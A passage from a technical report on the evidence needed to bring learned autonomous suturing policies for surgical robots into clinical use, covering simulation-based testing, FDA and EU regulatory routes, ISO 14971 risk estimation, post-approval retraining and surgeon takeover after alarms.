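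Alarm delay matters mainly because of what happens during the delay. The Danish tests could not show whether stopping would have helped, because the policy continued after each alarm. A simulator can save the scene at the moment of the alarm and run it forward twice, once with the policy continuing and once with the robot holding still until a surgeon could plausibly take over. Comparing the force and damage in the two runs shows whether stopping prevented harm or caused it.

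The physical trials should include some of the cases that failed in the search, to see whether they also fail outside the simulator. These must be run in addition to the 59 random trials, because deliberately chosen failures would distort the rate. If even one of the 59 fails, they no longer support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 20. A team that wants to allow for one failure has to plan 93 random trials from the start.

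## What clinical deployment requires and what simulated tests supply

Before a hospital can use a suturing policy on patients, the manufacturer needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or, in the European Union, a CE mark. Both depend on evidence about a specific use in specific patients. As of late 2026, neither the FDA nor the EU appears to have published rules specifically for robots that suture on their own.

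### Routes to the US market

A manufacturer can bring a new device to the US market in three main ways:

- In a 510(k) notification, it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, usually through non-clinical tests.
- In a De Novo request, it asks the FDA to classify a device that has no predicate according to its risk. If the FDA agrees, later devices can use this one as their predicate.
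- Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to Class III, the highest risk class.

To try an unapproved suturing robot on patients beforehand, a developer would normally need an investigational device exemption.

Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the FDA authorized 44 through 510(k) and five through De Novo. It put all of them in Class II, moderate risk. Only 19 had clinical test data, including the three most autonomous robots. Since none of the 49 sutures by itself, a suturing policy would have no obvious predicate for a 510(k) submission. De Novo therefore seems the more natural route for a supervised system, although the FDA could place it in Class III if it judged the risk high enough.

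Lee and colleagues also describe "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each cleared by comparison with the previous device, ends in a very different machine. A company's first device might automate the endoscope, the next might suggest entry points, and the last might drive the needle, a task the original predicate never performed.

In September 2026, the FDA issued a 50-page draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices. It covers stability and delay, control of instrument position, visualization, software, clinical data and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026). Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from a medical-device insurer, explains that the draft excludes autonomous robots, though some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. The draft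 covers systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A policy that drives a needle while a surgeon watches could arguably count as either autonomous or supervised.

The FDA scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December 2026, with terminology among the topics. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the agency to address questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulation in the draft. AI and surgical robots are both among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

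An August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI may also become relevant. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA paper sets no current expectations. The FDA's definition of a generative AI-enabled device includes any device in which generative methods are integral to the function. A diffusion policy might qualify because it generates its movements, although the agency's examples include risk scores and prescriptions rather than surgery.

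The paper outlines non-clinical benchmarking followed by confirmation under clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the options for confirmation. For suturing, the policy could compute movements during real operations while the surgeon does all the sewing. Developers would learn how often the policy disagreed with the surgeon or set off its alarm, at no risk to the patient. But they would not see how the policy handled the results of its own movements, because every image would show the results of the surgeon's.

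### What cleared robots do by themselves

Only two of the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed had machine-learning features in their FDA documents. These features helped register the patient's position, steer the endoscope and measure distances. A camera that moves automatically could disrupt a suturing policy trained with a fixed view.

Some machines already act on tissue without a surgeon guiding each movement. *Surgery 4.0* gives laser eye surgery, radiosurgery and bone milling as examples. In eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers carry out a programmed sequence. These machines are good precedents for supervision but weak ones for learned suturing, because each follows a plan fixed beforehand and none has to steer a needle through soft tissue that shifts and deforms.

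Two clearances in 2026 covered tracking and force feedback, not autonomous suturing. LEM Surgical (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared new functions for its Dynamis spine robot, which can track several vertebrae while one arm steadies a segment and the other intervenes. The company did not state in its announcement how autonomously the second arm operates. Vertebrae are much easier to track than bowel because each one keeps its shape. The other clearance, in March, was for force-feedback instruments for Intuitive's da Vinci. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, Intuitive's submission included cybersecurity tests, which a networked suturing robot would need too.

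### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

In the EU, a suturing robot falls under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745. The manufacturer has to compile technical documents and a clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) checks these before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark.

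A device's risk class also affects what clinical evidence it needs. The MDR puts closed-loop treatment devices in its highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. It is debatable whether finding a wound in an endoscope image counts as diagnosis, but if it does, the manufacturer would normally have to run a clinical investigation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. After negotiators agreed on amendments in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements*. Under the original timetable, all rules would have applied by 2 August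 2027. The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, according to an account of the enacted text by IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) says that manufacturers will have to meet the AI Act and the MDR in parallel. They should be able to do so in one conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

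The amendments narrow the term "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks. An alarm that stops the needle would clearly qualify. A suturing policy might not, because its purpose is automation, which the recitals exclude. But the AI Act also classes an AI system as high-risk if it is itself a device that needs third-party assessment, so a policy may be high-risk on that ground. A manufacturer that sells the policy as part of a larger robot would probably want a notified body's view before relying on the distinction between safety and automation.

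These rules could change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of products. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to these devices.

### Estimating the risk of a moved camera

Manufacturers usually organise their safety evidence around ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces their risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the device is in use, the manufacturer keeps checking these estimates against experience.

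For one hazard, the estimate could look like this:

*P*<sub>harm</sub> = *P*<sub>camera moves</sub> × *P*<sub>needle misplaced</sub> × *P*<sub>injury</sub>

where each probability assumes that the previous event has happened. Suppose the endoscope moves in 5% of insertions, the policy then misplaces the needle half the time, and one misplaced needle in ten injures something important. The result is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or one injury in 400 insertions. Over the 24 stitches of a joined bowel, the chance of at least one such injury is about 6%.

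Simulation is best suited to estimating the middle factor. The first would have to come from recordings of operations, and the last from anatomy and tissue tests. Even a very accurate simulator would therefore leave the estimate of harm uncertain.

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should also reduce risk in a set order, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures, and only then by relying on warnings and training. For this hazard, an alarm would be a protective measure, and if it prevented nine out of ten injuries, the risk would fall to one in 4,000 insertions. A design change, such as locking the endoscope while the policy drives the needle, could nearly eliminate the hazard. The manufacturer would then have to assess the new risks that the lock creates, such as a surgeon being unable to move the endoscope to follow a needle that has left the view.

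IEC 80601-2-77 supplements the general standard for electrical medical equipment with requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It covers basic safety and essential performance, meaning performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer would have to decide whether placing the needle within, say, 2 mm of its target is essential. If it is, a camera shift that causes a 5 mm miss is a safety failure even if the needle still comes out on the other side.

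A related technical report, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, describes autonomy by function. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, it identifies whether a person or the system generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. In SutureBot, a person selects the entry and exit points, and the policy generates and executes the movements. The person still has to monitor the stitch, which a single autonomy level would not show.

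### When a simulation counts as evidence

The FDA's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) sets out how manufacturers can justify the use of a simulation. Its nonbinding recommendations build on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether its results match the real world.

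The guidance applies to models built on physics or other first principles and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It would therefore cover the AMBF scene, but not world models such as Cosmos-Surg-dVRK. A company could still submit results from a world model, but it would have to justify them another way. The policy is also a neural network, but it is the device under test rather than the simulator.

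Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented the method in a webinar of the same title. The method has nine steps, illustrated here with the claim "The policy tolerates a 5 degree camera shift."

The team first has to state a specific question about the real world rather than about the model, such as "If the endoscope pivots by up to 5 degrees at its port before an insertion, does the needle still enter this tissue within 3 mm of the mark?" "Is the policy robust?" is too broad. The pivot matters because it can shift the view twice as far as turning the camera in place. This question covers only camera movements before the insertion, so movements during it would need their own tests.

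The team next states the context of use, which is the simulation's role in answering the question. They could use the simulator to estimate entry errors at many angles and a physical robot to check a few of those estimates. They would need animal tests to find out what a misplaced needle does to living tissue.

The team then assesses model risk, which is the possibility that a wrong simulation leads to a wrong decision and harms someone. In V&V 40, this risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

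| Use of the simulator | Influence on the decision | Consequence of an error | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing camera angles for physical tests | Low | Mostly wasted laboratory time | Software checks and a few comparisons |
| Filling in angles between physical tests | Medium | Misplaced stitches | Phantom trials at several angles |
| Serving as the only evidence that a surgeon may move the camera | High | Possible injury to bowel or vessels | Many physical trials across tissues and robots |

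The last use would save few physical trials, because validating the simulator would take so many.

In steps 4 to 6, the team chooses its evidence, sets a target for each part and explains why it should be enough. Pathmanathan recommends taking this plan to the FDA before the study starts. For the camera claim, the evidence could include:

- a code check, such as turning the virtual camera by 5 degrees in place and confirming that a point 100 mm away shifts by 8.7 mm
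- a calculation check, such as halving the simulator's time step and seeing whether the entry error changes
- a validation test, in which the same policy sews a physical phantom with the endoscope at measured angles

The guidance ranks levels of evidence but does not set a required level. For example, its levels for validation samples run from a single sample, through several, to a statistically relevant number. To show a miss rate below 1 in 20 at 5 degrees, that number is again 59 physical insertions, with no misses.

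Steps 7 to 9 are to carry out the plan, judge the results and report them. How close the results come to the safety limit matters a great deal. Suppose that, at 5 degrees, 95% of entries lie within 2.1 mm of the mark in simulation and within 2.6 mm on the physical phantom. Both results pass the 3 mm limit. If surgeons required 2.5 mm, the policy would pass in simulation but fail on the physical phantom.

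The published evidence would not meet the requirements of this process. Moghani and colleagues moved the camera only in simulation, Zbinden and colleagues compared simulated with physical suturing only in an undisturbed scene, and Empleo and colleagues did not report their camera angles. None of these studies set out to support a regulatory claim. A team could run the missing phantom trials with existing equipment.

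### Retraining a policy after approval

A manufacturer would probably want to improve its policy as new recordings came in. In the United States, its original submission can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects on safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan still need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment.

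Retraining a suturing policy with more camera angles can change every parameter in its network, so it may affect more than how the policy handles camera changes. In Moghani and colleagues' tests, the policies that performed best with a swapped view performed worst with unfamiliar needles. A plan for a suturing policy should therefore require the manufacturer to repeat the needle, lighting and tissue-movement tests as well as the camera test. The alarm also needs recalibrating, because retrained networks may disagree more or less than before in ordinary scenes.

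A simulator is useful because the team can rerun thousands of scenes after each change. But if a change made the policy grip the thread too hard, for example, tests in scenes without thread would not detect it.

The FDA was also planning guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and on human-factors information in submissions. MedTech Dive reported that the agency could finalise both in fiscal 2026 if resources allowed.

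### Handing a half-inserted needle to the surgeon

Most proposals for supervised suturing rely on the surgeon to take over when something goes wrong, so the surgeon has to notice the problem. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A single needle throw is much shorter than that, but 24 throws at SutureBot's limit of two minutes each would take 48 minutes, and the surgeon would have little to do if the policy worked well.

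An alarm can help the surgeon notice a problem, but the surgeon still needs time to understand it and act. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured this delay in a driving simulator, where 26 drivers took back control in situations that were not urgent. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. Surgeons are trained specialists and might respond faster, especially to an urgent alarm, but they may not be able to see the tip of the needle, whereas a driver can usually see the road.

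At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes 4 seconds, so in 4.6 seconds the tissue in the earlier example, which swings 5 mm to either side, could move the full 10 mm against a stationary needle. At the illustrative stiffness of 0.1 N/mm, that would produce up to 1 N of force. If the policy instead keeps moving, at 15 movements per second, it makes about 69 movements in that time.

The surgeon then has to decide whether to finish the stitch or back the needle out. Both require rotating the needle about the centre of its arc, which may have moved with the tissue. The hand controllers may also point in a different direction from the instrument, because the policy has been moving it. If the robot handed over control without aligning them, the first movement could twist the needle. Taking over at this point is hard, because half of all needle-driving gestures in Hutchinson and colleagues' videos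 contained an error even though the surgeon had been in control throughout.

The AI Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state". Simply stopping while a needle is halfway through a blood vessel may not be safe, so the developer would have to find out which response is safe.

Existing robot tests provide little evidence on how well surgeons can take over while the needle is in tissue. The takeovers in Thompson and colleagues' trials involved no needle, and Empleo and colleagues let the policy continue after each alarm. A useful study would seat surgeons at a dVRK console, disturb a phantom while the needle was inside it, and record the takeover time, the highest force and the damage to the phantom.

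Such a study would need to keep alarms rare, because surgeons who expect one every few minutes will be better prepared than surgeons who see one a month. A simulator could provide many uneventful stitches between disturbances, but the surgeon would need realistic images and preferably realistic forces at the controls.

Clinical deployment also requires training. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* assigns responsibility for training and credentials to the physicians, hospitals and other facilities that use these robots. With a learned suturing policy, surgeons would have to practise taking over from the robot and maintain their own suturing skills, because they would have to complete any stitches it could not finish.

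### What is available and what is missing

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to show | Evidence by late 2026 | What simulation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | Which operation and patients the policy is for, and which it excludes | Learned policies have sewn suture pads, which represent no particular patient group | Varied anatomy, if built from patient scans |
| Tissue properties | Performance across the stiffness, thickness and swelling found in those patients | The Danish pad is probably rigid; ACT completed no whole stitch in new wound shapes | Tests across a measured range, in a soft-tissue simulator |
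| Force limits | A limit based on real tissue and a way to measure force during surgery | SutureBot's policies receive no force readings | Comparison of gentle and rough insertions |
| Alarm performance | Missed alarms, false alarms and delays over whole stitches | Huang and colleagues' ensemble detected 32.2% of failures in other surgical tasks | Many rare or dangerous failures |
| Takeover | Surgeons regain control without injuring tissue | No takeover with a needle in tissue in the tests of learned suturing described here | Practice and repeatable emergencies |
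| Software changes | A plan for retesting each new version | SutureBot and the Danish study each report on fixed policies | Repeated tests on the same scenes |
| Animal and human trials | Healing, leaks and injuries in living tissue | STAR sewed bowel in four live pigs, but it plans its stitches | Choice of conditions to test first |
| Monitoring after release | Records of injuries, alarms, takeovers and camera positions | None, because no such product is known to be on sale | Reconstruction of reported failures |

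Simulation can't supply the evidence for the animal and human rows, because healing takes days and depends on living tissue. It can help with the force and tissue rows, but only after someone has measured real tissue and checked the simulator against those measurements.

Monitoring could supply the missing data on camera and tissue movement. The manufacturer would need to count surgeons' corrections as well as injuries, because a surgeon may correct many bad stitches before they cause harm.

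### How soon to begin with patients

Supporters of gradual introduction argue that supervised automation could make surgery more consistent. *A systematic review of robotic surgery* reports pre-clinical and clinical evidence that automation may standardise technique and reduce complications, though it included only ten studies. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) links interest in autonomous robots to hopes of better precision and fewer errors. A fair assessment also compares robots with surgeons, who make mistakes too. On phantoms, STAR needed fewer corrections per stitch than surgeons did.

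A gradual programme could begin with shadow deployment, then let the robot hold the thread, and only later let it drive a needle. Its first stitches could be in skin, where a surgeon can see and replace them, rather than in a blood vessel. In a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University calls for patient-specific models that keep the robot within protective boundaries. He also wants the surgeon and the robot to share an understanding of the situation. Both conditions would suit a programme that widens the robot's task as evidence accumulates.

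Delaying clinical use also delays evidence that can come only from patients. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach may suit software whose advice a doctor can check before acting. It is harder to justify for robotic suturing, because monitoring detects a perforated vessel only after the injury.

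The case against starting now is that little is known. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* notes a lack of studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. Even SutureBot's best policy never completed a whole stitch once the researchers changed the scene. Lee and colleagues think making the surgeon the final decision-maker may be adequate for today's cleared robots, but doubt it will be for more autonomous ones.

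Introducing autonomy gradually could also weaken the surgeon oversight meant to keep it safe. In another commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health want surgeons to keep developing the judgement they need to oversee autonomous systems. But if robots take over the easy stitches, trainees may get less practice before they have to step in on a difficult one.

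The case for starting shadow deployment and thread handling is fairly strong, because the surgeon still places every stitch. Letting a policy drive the needle under supervision, however, is acceptable only if surgeons can take over in time, so takeover trials on phantoms and then on live animals should come before the first patient.
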